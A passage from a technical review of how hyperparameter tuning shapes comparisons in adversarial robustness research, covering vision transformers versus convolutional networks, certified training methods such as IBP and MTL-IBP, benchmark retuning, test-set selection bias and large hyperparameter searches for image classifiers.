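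ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network that redesigns ResNet with ideas borrowed from transformers, did better than either. Trained adversarially with its usual heavy augmentation, it scored 0.08%, about the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. With the light recipe it reached 44.44%, ahead of XCiT-S12 at 41.78% and DeiT-S at 37.90%, even though the search for that recipe had been run on a transformer. DeiT-S's lead over ResNet-50 is therefore poor evidence that attention makes networks more robust than convolution does.

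The light recipe did not suit every architecture either. PoolFormer, which replaces attention with simple averaging, collapsed at a weight decay of 0.5. Debenedetti and colleagues went back to a weight decay of 0.05 for that network, and the other changes together improved it by only 0.64 points.

### Pre-training, gradient clipping and the optimizer

In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested training choices on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at a radius of 8/255. They used ViT-B, a plain vision transformer, and Swin-B, which restricts attention to local windows. Both networks started from weights pre-trained on clean ImageNet images. Without this pre-training, robust accuracy was about 16 points lower on average, because the networks could not fit their training images. Pre-training on the much larger ImageNet-21K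 brought no further gain.

Some networks failed to train without gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient used in each weight update. On CIFAR-10, ViT-B scored 48.33% under AutoAttack with clipping and 10%, or chance, without it. DeiT-S behaved the same way, but Swin-B lost only 0.38 points without clipping. The original DeiT recipe has no clipping, so someone using it on these datasets could have concluded that DeiT-S was unsuited to adversarial training.

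Mo and colleagues recommend stochastic gradient descent, whereas Bai and colleagues had partly blamed it for DeiT-S's poor result with convolutional settings. On CIFAR-10, ViT-B reached 49.06% with stochastic gradient descent and sudden drops in the learning rate, compared with 46.16% with AdamW and a cyclic schedule. On Imagenette the difference was only 0.20 points. The two studies differ in dataset, pre-training and augmentation, and Mo and colleagues used only one initial learning rate and one weight decay for AdamW. The schedule also mattered. Swin-B with AdamW fell to chance when the learning rate dropped suddenly but trained normally with the cyclic schedule.

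They also disagree with Debenedetti and colleagues about augmentation. CutMix and MixUp improved ViT-B's robustness on CIFAR-10, and only RandAugment lowered it. Pre-training may explain the difference, because Debenedetti and colleagues ran their search from random starting weights.

When they compared architectures, Mo and colleagues trained the transformers with this improved recipe and the convolutional networks with a default one. On Imagenette, the small Swin-Ti scored 71.80% and ResNet-50 scored 61.00%. On CIFAR-10, Swin-Ti scored 43.98% and ResNet-50 scored 49.02%. The unequal tuning favours the transformers, so it could have inflated their lead on Imagenette but cannot explain their deficit on CIFAR-10, which Mo and colleagues suspect is due to the images' low resolution. On the full ImageNet dataset, their Swin-B scored 38.61% and a wide ResNet scored 38.14%, a lead that even a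 modest improvement in the ResNet's recipe would erase.

### What aligned settings control for

One response to unequal tuning is to train every network with the same settings. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) trained 49 architectures on ImageNet for 100 epochs each, with the same learning-rate schedule shape and the same light augmentation. It ranked transformers as the most robust to adversarial attacks and convolutional networks as the least. The settings still differed, because transformers fail to train with stochastic gradient descent in this setup. Tang and colleagues used AdamW for them and stochastic gradient descent for the convolutional networks.

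The ranking comes from ordinary training, so it does not describe adversarially trained networks. An ordinarily trained ViT-B/16 resisted their attacks on 22.3% of images at an l-infinity radius of 0.5/255 but on only 0.06% at 2/255. Bai and colleagues saw the same pattern, with DeiT-S leading ResNet-50 by 4.3 points at a radius of 0.001 but both scoring zero at 4/255. The order can change even at these small radii. Under PGD, DeiT networks beat ResNeXt, a variant of ResNet, at 0.5/255 but lost to it at 2/255.

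When two networks are trained with aligned settings, a difference between them can't be due to one having more epochs or heavier augmentation, but the settings may still suit one network better. In results from Tang and colleagues, replacing ViT-B/16's usual recipe, DeiT's, with the aligned one lowered its clean accuracy from 75.1% to 66.7% but raised its resistance to attacks at the smallest radius from 18.7% to 22.3%.

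In the ranking of architectures, MobileNetV3, a lightweight convolutional network, had to use stochastic gradient descent like the other convolutional networks. Switching it to AdamW raised its clean accuracy from 69.2% to 73.6% and its accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 21.6%. AdamW usually made ordinary ResNets less robust, so no single optimizer would have been fair to both. Tang and colleagues conclude from such results that fair comparisons should align the training techniques. But the results are at least as good a reason to give each architecture its own hyperparameter search.

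The aligned recipe also affected their conclusion about adversarial training. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 18.5 points for ResNet-50 but only 6.5 for ViT-B/16, which they took as a sign that it suits transformers better. But with the aligned recipe, ViT-B/16 had started 8.5 points below what it could reach with DeiT's. When they trained it on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, clean accuracy rose by 3.3 points with the aligned recipe and fell by 0.4 with DeiT's. The training radii were very different, at 16/255 and 0.5/255, so the recipe may not be the only cause. Training on attacked images alone with DeiT's recipe failed to converge, much as it had for Bai and colleagues.

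A short shared schedule can also hide a difference between architectures. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) trained a series of networks between ResNet and ConvNeXt with a fast training script. With ordinary training, all of them reached clean accuracies a little above 70%, whereas ConvNeXt clearly outperforms ResNet in the setup its designers used.

### Shared recipes that reverse the order

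Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained ConvNeXt-T and the similarly sized transformer ViT-S with the same sequence of four recipes. They also replaced each network's first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a short stack of convolutions. The table gives AutoAttack scores for these modified networks, in per cent, at an l-infinity radius of 4/255. Each recipe keeps the changes from the row above.

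| Shared recipe | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, random crops only, 50 epochs | 37.6 | 34.4 | +3.2 |
| Start from a network trained on clean images | 42.2 | 44.3 | −2.1 |
| Add heavy augmentation | 47.5 | 44.0 | +3.5 |
| Train for 300 epochs | 49.5 | 48.1 | +1.4 |

Both networks were trained with the same recipe in each row, but their order changes twice. Starting from a clean network helped the transformer by 9.9 points and ConvNeXt-T by 4.6. Heavy augmentation then helped ConvNeXt-T by 5.3 points and slightly hurt the transformer. The transformer would have ranked first in a benchmark that used only the second recipe and last in one that used only the third. When both networks kept their original first layers, ConvNeXt-T led under every recipe, but its lead ranged from 2.5 to 7.3 points.

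These results also limit the advice to avoid heavy augmentation. Singh and colleagues found, as Debenedetti and colleagues had, that ConvNeXt fails to train with heavy augmentation from random starting weights. Starting from a network trained on clean images removed the problem. The light recipe's 44.44% was a large improvement on a failed run, but their best small ConvNeXt reached 50.2%, 5.8 points more, with help from the new first layer and longer training. Light augmentation had been the best choice in a search that held the starting weights fixed, and changing them allowed a better recipe.

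Longer training improved the transformer by 4.1 points and ConvNeXt-T by 2.0, so a benchmark with a small training budget would favour the convolutional network. It is unclear whether more epochs or separate tuning would close the remaining 1.4-point gap. Singh and colleagues varied weight decay and label smoothing around their default values and found no effect on robustness, so those two settings are less likely to account for a large shortfall.

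The ranking of the two networks also depends on the attack. Singh and colleagues tested them against l2 perturbations, which were not used in training either network. After 300 epochs, ViT-S scored 50.4% at an l2 radius of 2 and ConvNeXt-T scored 48.4%, although ViT-S had trailed under the l-infinity norm.

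## Certified training after the older methods were tuned

Certified training prepares a network so that a verification program can prove many of its answers correct for every allowed perturbation. Newer methods have beaten older ones by wide margins, partly because the older methods' hyperparameters were poorly chosen. In the published figures for CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 2/255, the newer method MTL-IBP led the older CROWN-IBP by 9.3 points of certified accuracy. The lead fell to 7.3 points in a 2025 benchmark that retuned both methods, and to 3.6 points after a larger hyperparameter search in 2026.

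### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains every value a unit could take under any allowed perturbation. Suppose that a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix W and adds b. If the inputs lie within r of the values μ, the outputs lie within r′ of μ′, where

$$\mu'=W\mu+b\qquad\text{and}\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

and |W| is W with its minus signs removed. ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, acts on both ends of each range. At the last layer, the ranges give a lower bound on the margin, the correct class's score minus another class's score. If this bound is positive for every other class, no allowed perturbation changes the answer.

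For example, suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3. One layer computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and the margin is h₂ − h₁.

| Quantity | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0 to 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| h₁ | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 |
| h₂ | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| IBP's lower bound on the margin | 0.2 | −0.2 |
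| True smallest margin | 0.4 | 0.2 |

At radius 0.1 the bound is positive, which proves that the answer is robust. At radius 0.2 the answer is still robust, but the proof fails because IBP combines the smallest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.3, with the largest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.7, and x₁ cannot have both values at once.

Computing the usual loss from these lower bounds gives a verified loss that is never below the true worst case:

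$$L_{\text{adv}}\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\ \le\ L_{\text{ver}}$$

Here L_adv is the loss on the image that an attack finds. Training on L_ver favours weights that keep the ranges narrow, but it greatly reduces clean accuracy. The seven-layer convolutional network that most of this research uses reaches 91.27% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, but only about 67% with IBP training at 2/255.

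### What a certificate settles

After training, researchers usually check the network with a slower method, branch and bound. It splits a ReLU whose input could have either sign into two cases and bounds each case separately. It keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. In the example at radius 0.2, one split is enough. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the margin is 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. Otherwise h₁ is zero and the margin is at least 0.4.

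Certified accuracy counts only the images on which a network is proven robust, so no future attack can lower it, though a better verifier or a longer time limit may raise it. A verifier certified one MTL-IBP network on 64.41% of test images at 2/255, and the network withstood attack on 67.69%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. A network trained with PGD adversarial training withstood AutoAttack on 72.41%, but the verifier could not prove it robust on any of the first ten images it tried, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

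Certified accuracy still depends on the verifier. For that MTL-IBP network, IBP alone certifies 0.62% of images, while branch and bound certifies 64.41%. For an IBP-trained network, the figures are 54.22% and 55.99%. Differences in certified accuracy between papers can therefore come partly from the verifiers they used.

### The methods

The re-evaluations cover two older methods and several newer ones:

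- IBP training minimises L_ver over the full radius, now usually with special starting weights, an extra regulariser and batch normalisation.
- CROWN-IBP uses interval bounds for the inner layers and tighter linear bounds for the final output.
- SABR runs an attack and applies IBP only to a small box around the image that the attack finds.
- TAPS applies IBP to the first part of the network and PGD to the rest.
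- STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small box.
- MTL-IBP, which De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, introduced, minimises the weighted average (1 − α)L_adv + αL_ver.

The newer methods' losses can fall below the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss doesn't prove that a network is robust. The certificates are still as valid as those for the older methods, because the verifier checks the finished network and its result doesn't rely on how the network was trained.

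### CTBench

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, argue that earlier papers quoted rivals' results from different schedules and verifiers, and systematically under-tuned hyperparameters. They implemented the methods in one codebase with the same seven-layer network. All networks were trained on schedules of the same form, which increased the radius from zero and then held it at its full value. They checked every network with the same branch-and-bound verifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

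For each method, they tuned the penalty on large weights, the share of clean loss in the objective, some of the method's own coefficients and, in some settings, the training radius. They also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. The table gives published and retuned accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Change in certified accuracy |
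|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 66.84 → 67.49 | 52.85 → 55.99 | +3.14 |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 → 67.60 | 53.97 → 57.11 | +3.14 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.24 → 77.86 | 62.84 → 63.61 | +0.77 |
| 2/255 | TAPS | 75.09 → 74.44 | 61.56 → 61.27 | −0.29 |
| 2/255 | STAPS | 79.76 → 77.05 | 62.98 → 64.21 | +1.23 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.11 → 78.82 | 63.24 → 64.41 | +1.17 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.94 → 48.51 | 34.97 → 35.28 | +0.31 |
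| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.29 → 48.25 | 33.38 → 32.59 | −0.79 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.38 → 52.71 | 35.13 → 35.34 | +0.21 |
| 8/255 | TAPS | 49.76 → 49.96 | 35.10 → 35.25 | +0.15 |
| 8/255 | STAPS | 52.82 → 51.49 | 34.65 → 35.11 | +0.46 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35 → 54.28 | 35.44 → 35.41 | −0.03 |

At a radius of 2/255, the two older methods improved the most, and MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy shrank from 10.39 to 8.42 points, which is still large. At 8/255, the lead shrank from 0.47 to 0.13 points, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated runs. MTL-IBP still had much higher clean accuracy at that radius, and its lead grew from 4.41 to 5.77 points. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, IBP left 8.15% more images uncertified than the best newer method before retuning and 2.48% more after. Mao and colleagues conclude that the advantage of recent methods over IBP drops significantly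 at large radii.

Better hyperparameters account for only part of these gains. IBP's 3.14-point gain at 2/255 probably comes partly from the stronger verifier, because the retuned network scores 54.22% when certified with IBP. Five of the six methods also lost clean accuracy at 2/255. CROWN-IBP lost 3.92 points of clean accuracy and gained 3.14 points of certified accuracy, so its new settings may only have moved it along the trade-off between the two.

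In one case, Mao and colleagues could separate the effect of their code from the effect of tuning. IBP's published certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.3 was 93.10%. Their code reached 93.18% with the same hyperparameters and 93.80% with tuned ones. They warn against generalising from this, because their corrections to the code allowed settings that the old code could not use.

### SABR on Tiny ImageNet

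The benchmark also left some methods under-tuned. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 64 × 64 images, and researchers usually test networks on it at a radius of 1/255. SABR's original paper reported 20.46% certified accuracy at that radius. De Palma and colleagues reported 26.09% for MTL-IBP, but when they retuned SABR, it performed about as well as their own loss functions, so most of MTL-IBP's apparent lead had come from tuning.

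Two years later, Mao and colleagues measured SABR's certified accuracy at 20.96%, below CROWN-IBP's 22.14%. They had mostly kept the published size of SABR's box, tried only larger boxes as alternatives, and settled on 0.4 of the radius. With the boxes selected in the 2026 search, which were 0.001 to 0.002 of the radius, SABR reached 28.86% certified accuracy and 40.61% clean accuracy. The benchmark's search had left out these smaller boxes, just as Rice and colleagues' search over weight decay had left out values that would have changed the result.

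### Pareto fronts and the 2026 search

A single score per method doesn't show the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. At 2/255, MTL-IBP has 80.11% clean and 63.24% certified accuracy with its original settings, and 78.82% and 64.41% with the benchmark's, so neither result is better on both measures. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos therefore compare methods by their Pareto fronts in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). A result is on a method's Pareto front if no other result for that method is higher on one measure without being lower on the other.

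For each of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, they found the front with an automated search:

1. Train networks with ten random combinations of settings and measure clean accuracy and a cheap estimate of certified accuracy.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts both scores from the settings, with its uncertainty.
3. Train a network with the settings that the model expects to extend the front most, and update the model.
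4. Stop after 100 networks, repeat the whole search from two more random starts and merge the three fronts.
5. Run branch and bound, for up to 1,000 seconds per image, on the networks along the merged front, leaving out near-duplicates.

The search covered the optimizer, learning rate, schedule, regularisation, training radius, attack settings and each method's own coefficients. The table shows the benchmark's CIFAR-10 results next to points that Kaulen and colleagues picked from their fronts for comparison. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

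| Radius | Method | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
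| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

CROWN-IBP's results changed most. Kaulen and colleagues describe a gain of nearly 6 points in clean accuracy at 2/255 over the best earlier result, which had 71.52% clean and 53.97% certified accuracy. The result they compare with it has 76.78% clean and 59.86% certified accuracy, so the gain is 5.26 points in clean accuracy and 5.89 points in certified accuracy. Other points on the front show a larger gain in clean accuracy. One has 77.69% clean and 57.11% certified accuracy. CROWN-IBP had the same certified accuracy in the benchmark, but inadequate tuning left its clean accuracy 10.09 points lower.

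The earlier 71.52% came from a different network and a longer schedule, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of the settings. Kaulen and colleagues provide a more informative comparison within one codebase. They retrained CROWN-IBP with published settings and got 67.26% clean accuracy. Only 57.82% of images withstood attack, so no verifier could have certified more than that. The tuned network's certified accuracy of 60.94% is therefore at least 3 points higher.

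One likely cause of the gain is the share of clean loss in training. Mao and colleagues allowed at most 30%, and their best CROWN-IBP run used none. The three CROWN-IBP configurations that Kaulen and colleagues list for 2/255 all end training with more than 60%. Kaulen and colleagues also ran CROWN-IBP without a computational shortcut because it usually did better that way, so this may account for some of the gain.

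At 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP remain on the front for all methods combined. SABR tends to have higher clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP slightly higher certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods are on the front, and the older two are ahead where clean accuracy is high. IBP, for instance, reaches 62.20% clean accuracy and 28.33% certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

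Even these fronts may fall short of the best achievable. The search used a batch size of 512 to make full use of the hardware, although preliminary runs suggested that large batches hurt performance. The CROWN-IBP front at 2/255 was also still improving in the last 25 trials of each run.

### Settings chosen on test images

Researchers have chosen settings on the same images they used for the final score. De Palma and colleagues say they "directly tune on the evaluation sets", to match what seemed to be standard practice, and name four earlier papers that did the same. Kaulen and colleagues list the 2025 benchmark as another example. They also tuned on the test images for their own main results, to keep those results comparable.

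They then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches, holding out a random 20% of the training images to choose settings. On the test images, the resulting fronts were worse than the original ones for every method at 2/255 and in most cases at 8/255. They concluded that previous evaluations had "substantially overestimated" performance. They plot the gap but do not quantify it. Some of it may come from training on 40,000 images instead of 50,000, since they do not say whether they retrained the chosen networks on the full set.

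De Palma and colleagues had run a smaller test of this kind. They chose α on held-out training images for MTL-IBP, SABR and a third method, and the chosen values still gave results about as good as the best for ordinary ReLU networks. But they searched only five values of one setting at each radius, which leaves much less room for selection bias than 300 trials over a dozen settings.

Choosing the best of several random seeds has a similar effect. Mao and colleagues say that earlier papers ran three seeds and reported the best. If results are normally distributed across seeds, the best of three is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 had a standard deviation of 0.37 points in their runs, so reporting the best of three would add about 0.3 points. Kaulen and colleagues trained each configuration once during the search, which also favours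 lucky runs. They disregard differences of up to 0.5 points from earlier results.

Under-tuning and selection on test images bias a score in opposite directions. In the lay summary of *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, published by the ICML 2026 conference, Kaulen and colleagues write that earlier evaluations often underestimated certified training methods, especially older ones. This is compatible with their finding of overestimation. Let best(A) now be the accuracy that method A's best recipe would have on new images, S(A) the shortfall on new images and B(A) the bias from selecting on the test set. Then

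$$\mathrm{reported}(A)=\mathrm{best}(A)-S(A)+B(A)$$

The shortfall and the bias could cancel out in a single score, but in a comparison they often favour the same method. Suppose an old and a new method could both reach 60%. If the old one has a shortfall of 3 points and a bias of 0.5, its reported score is 57.5%. If the new one has no shortfall and a bias of 1, its score is 61%. The new method then appears to lead by 3.5 points when the true difference is zero.

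Retuning an older method on the same test images removes its shortfall but increases the selection bias in its results. Some of the gains in both re-evaluations are therefore probably inflated. Selection bias is unlikely to explain why CROWN-IBP gained almost 9 points in clean accuracy over the benchmark, since CROWN-IBP also gained almost 4 points in certified accuracy. But selection bias could easily explain MTL-IBP's gain of 0.13 points in certified accuracy at 2/255.

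### Compute cost and replies

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the searches for all four methods took about 880 hours, and verifying the networks on their fronts took about 3,900 more, with one Nvidia H100 GPU per experiment. On Tiny ImageNet, the searches alone took about 5,400 hours. Kaulen and colleagues found that limiting verification on CIFAR-10 to 100 seconds per image instead of 1,000 gave nearly the same fronts. They describe the time saving as more than tenfold, but the time they report for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208, a factor of about six. Cutting the number of trials worsened the results more, so they advise reducing verification time first.

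The 2026 paper does not appear to have received a published reply from the researchers whose methods it affected. Some of them had already revised their own figures in the 2025 benchmark. Vechev co-authored SABR, and he and Mao co-authored TAPS and STAPS. In their benchmark, TAPS was the only method to lose certified accuracy at 2/255.

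## What large hyperparameter searches gain over default settings

Tuning can add a few points of robust accuracy or several tens of points, depending on how poor the starting settings are. In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) tested 19,208 training configurations, using about 50,000 GPU hours. They gave adversarial training its own learning rate, momentum and batch size instead of reusing the values from ordinary training. This lowered the error under attack, relative to its original value, by 5% on average in one comparison and by up to 43% in another.

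### No universal best value

An earlier study, *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues, 2019), focused on a few influential settings. It examined how the training radius and the share of attacked images in each batch affect accuracy and robustness.

The share of attacked images in each batch and the attack radius both affect the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. A batch with few attacked images mostly trains the network to classify clean ones. A larger radius makes the attacked images harder to classify, which can improve robustness but usually lowers clean accuracy. Duesterwald and colleagues describe the relationship between these settings and robustness as "surprisingly complex" and conclude that no single combination works well in all cases. A few trials may therefore not be enough to find a good combination.

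A complex surface makes the best combination of hyperparameters hard to find, but one combination may still be good enough for every dataset, depending on how much accuracy a compromise would lose on each. For example, *Generalist++* beat its baselines on ImageNet with two of its own settings copied from CIFAR-10.

Duesterwald and colleagues recommend an automated search that maximises robustness while keeping the loss of clean accuracy within a chosen limit. How much tuning improves on the default settings then depends on that limit. A default may be the best setting when users can give up only one percentage point of clean accuracy, but far from the best when they can give up ten.

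### Separate settings for ordinary and adversarial training

Mendes and colleagues studied training in two phases, where the network first learns from clean images and adversarial training then continues from the resulting weights. Earlier work had found that this saves computation and gives networks of similar quality. Each phase needs a learning rate, a momentum and a batch size, and the simplest default is to use the same values for both.

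They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 on SVHN and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The table lists the values they tried.

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate, in each phase | 0.1 or 0.01 |
| Momentum, in each phase | 0.9 or 0.99 for ResNet-50; 0 or 0.9 for the others |
| Batch size, in each phase | 256 or 512 for ResNet-50; 128 or 256 for the others |
| Step size of the training attack | 0.01 or 0.001 |
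| Share of training spent on the adversarial phase | 0, 30, 50, 70 or 100% |
| Share of attacked images in each adversarial batch | 30, 50, 70 or 100% |

If both phases use the same learning rate, momentum and batch size, the grid has 2³ × 2 × 5 × 4 = 320 combinations. Choosing these three settings separately for each phase multiplies this by eight, to 2,560. The total in Mendes and colleagues' search is much larger because they also varied the perturbation radius, the number of epochs and the number of attack steps.

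The search was large but coarse. Most settings had only two values, and the learning rates differed by a factor of ten, so the best rate could easily lie between them. The search did not include weight decay, which changed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by several points in other experiments. The longest runs lasted 16 epochs, whereas the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10 began after epoch 100. The results therefore apply to short training runs and may not predict the gains from tuning longer ones.

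### What the reductions of 80% and 43% compare

Mendes and colleagues measured each gain as a relative reduction in error:

$$\text{reduction}=\frac{E_{\text{same}}-E_{\text{different}}}{E_{\text{same}}}\times 100\%$$

E_same is the error when both phases use the same settings, and E_different is the error when the settings may differ between phases. The formula was applied in two ways, both with 16 epochs of training.

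The more demanding comparison was between the best configuration with shared settings and the best with separate settings. The other started from any possible settings for the clean phase, good or bad, and compared reusing them in the adversarial phase with choosing new ones. The reductions of 80% and 43% are the largest from this other comparison.

| Error to be minimised | Average reduction, best against best | Largest reduction, from any starting settings |
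|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 9% | about 80% |
| Error under attack | 5% | about 43% |
| Average of the two | 6% | about 56% |

If a network misclassifies 60% of images under attack, the typical 5% relative reduction in error lowers that to 57%, a gain of 3 accuracy points. The extreme reduction of 43% lowers it to 34.2%, a gain of almost 26 points. The typical gain is similar to the 3.47 points that Pang and colleagues gained under AutoAttack by raising weight decay on CIFAR-10, and much smaller than the 13 points that Debenedetti and colleagues gained on ImageNet by replacing a vision transformer's whole training recipe.

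The averages cover all three datasets. Mendes and colleagues plot each dataset separately but discuss figures mainly for SVHN, which had the largest best-against-best gains, up to about 30%. These gains came at the larger radius, when only 30% of the epochs (about five) used adversarial training. In the second comparison on SVHN, clean error fell by at least 50% in a tenth of the cases at a radius of 4/255, and by at least 65% in a tenth of the cases at 8/255.

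Neither comparison measures the tuning shortfall of a particular default recipe. But the best-against-best comparison gives a minimum for any default on the grid that uses the same settings in both phases. Such a default can score no higher than the best shared configuration, so

$$\mathrm{best}_{\text{separate}}-\mathrm{default}\ \ge\ \mathrm{best}_{\text{separate}}-\mathrm{best}_{\text{shared}}$$

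Suppose the best configuration with the same settings in both phases reaches 50% robust accuracy, and the best with separate settings reaches 52.5%. A default that scores 46% then falls 6.5 points short, but only 2.5 of those points come from sharing settings between phases. An ordinary search that keeps the settings equal could gain the other 4.

Some of the measured gain may also be luck, because the search with separate settings picks its best result from eight times as many configurations.

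A plausible cause of the ten largest reductions in the second comparison is that better networks used lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase. Mendes and colleagues argue that a network already trained on clean images needs only small changes to its weights, so large updates do more harm than good. This explains the lower learning rates, but less clearly the smaller batches, which make the updates noisier.

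This search used only datasets of digits or everyday photographs, so it did not measure how much tuning would gain on medical scans, satellite images or tabular records, where the data and the usual networks can be very different.

### Cheap training as a guide to expensive training

Mendes and colleagues found that adversarial training took up to seven times as long as ordinary training, which makes a hyperparameter search slow. Most of the extra time goes into computing the attack, so they tested whether training with a faster attack could identify good settings for training with 20-step PGD.

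For each configuration, they compared the errors of a network trained with the low-compute attack and one trained with the full attack. If these errors are strongly correlated across configurations, settings that work well with the low-compute attack usually work well with the full attack too. The table gives the correlations they report.

| Network and dataset | One-step training | PGD training with 5 or 10 steps |
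|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | above 95% | above 95% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | above 90% | above 80%, usually above 90% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN, radius 4/255 | about 70% | above 80%, usually above 90% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN, radius 8/255 | as low as 53% | above 80%, usually above 90% |

One-step training is least reliable at larger radii, where accuracy under multi-step attacks can suddenly collapse during training. A configuration that triggers this collapse performs poorly in one-step training even if it would work well with PGD.

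On ImageNet, one-step training cut the training time by a median of 54%, compared with 42% for five steps and 28% for ten. The saving varied between configurations because using fewer attack steps saves no time on clean images. One-step training saved up to 83% when the adversarial phase was long and many images were attacked.

A high correlation between faster and slower training over the whole grid doesn't guarantee that faster training finds the best configuration. If half the configurations barely train and the other half work well, both kinds of training will separate the two groups, and the correlation will be high even if the order within the better group is random. Choosing the best configuration depends on that order, so five or ten steps may be worth the extra time for the final choice among good configurations.

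Mendes and colleagues combined low-compute runs with runs that used more computation. They used taKG, an optimizer that fits a statistical model to completed runs and uses it to choose the next configuration and how much computation to spend on it. Their version could reduce both the number of epochs and the number of attack steps. They simulated each search 20 times by looking up results from their stored runs, and scored configurations by the average of clean and adversarial error.

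The table shows how many times faster this version reached each alternative's final result. HyperBand starts many short runs and continues only the promising ones. The Bayesian optimizer in the last column also predicts which settings will do well, but trains every network in full.

| Dataset | taKG, reducing only epochs | HyperBand | Bayesian optimizer, full runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.1 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
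| ImageNet | 1.28 | 1.97 | 2.45 |

On CIFAR-10, the search took 22 hours, compared with 32 when only the epochs could vary. This is a saving of 31% (Mendes and colleagues say about 40%). Reducing only the attack steps worked less well than reducing only the epochs, so a researcher who can use just one of these shortcuts is better off reducing the epochs.

The largest speed-up was on SVHN at a radius of 8/255, where one-step training had the weakest correlation with 20-step training. The optimizer could also use five-step and ten-step runs, which were much better predictors. Tuning everything with one-step training would mean relying on the weaker correlation alone.

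### Learning rates for transferred and query-based attacks

A search also needs an attack to score the networks, and the choice of attack can reverse the result, as it did for the learning rate in Zimmer and Karame's experiments. They tuned networks trained on clean images and included adversarially trained networks only for comparison, so their study does not measure how much robustness adversarial training loses when its hyperparameters are not tuned.

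The experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 epochs, with early stopping, and varied one setting at a time. The defaults were a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005, a momentum of 0.9 and a batch size of 128. The transferred attack used adversarial examples built on ten substitute networks with default settings. The query-based attack was Square Attack with 500 queries per image. Both attacks used an l-infinity radius of 8/255 and 1,000 test images.

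They then varied the learning rate on ImageNet as well. The table gives accuracies in per cent for single networks at selected rates.

| Dataset | Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Under transferred attack | Under query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0002 | 84 | 49 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0008 | 87 | 39 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 95 | 0 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 (default) | 95 | 0 | 26 |
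| ImageNet | 0.002 | 56 | 21 | 23 |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 69 | 11 | 34 |

On CIFAR-10, the default learning rate falls 49 points short of the best rate under the transferred attack but only 3 points short under the query-based one. Those 3 points may be noise, since Zimmer and Karame's separate momentum experiment gives 29% for the same default configuration. On ImageNet, a rate of 0.1 falls 10 points short under the transferred attack but is the best rate tested under the query-based one. The best rates against transferred attacks also lower clean accuracy, by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on ImageNet.

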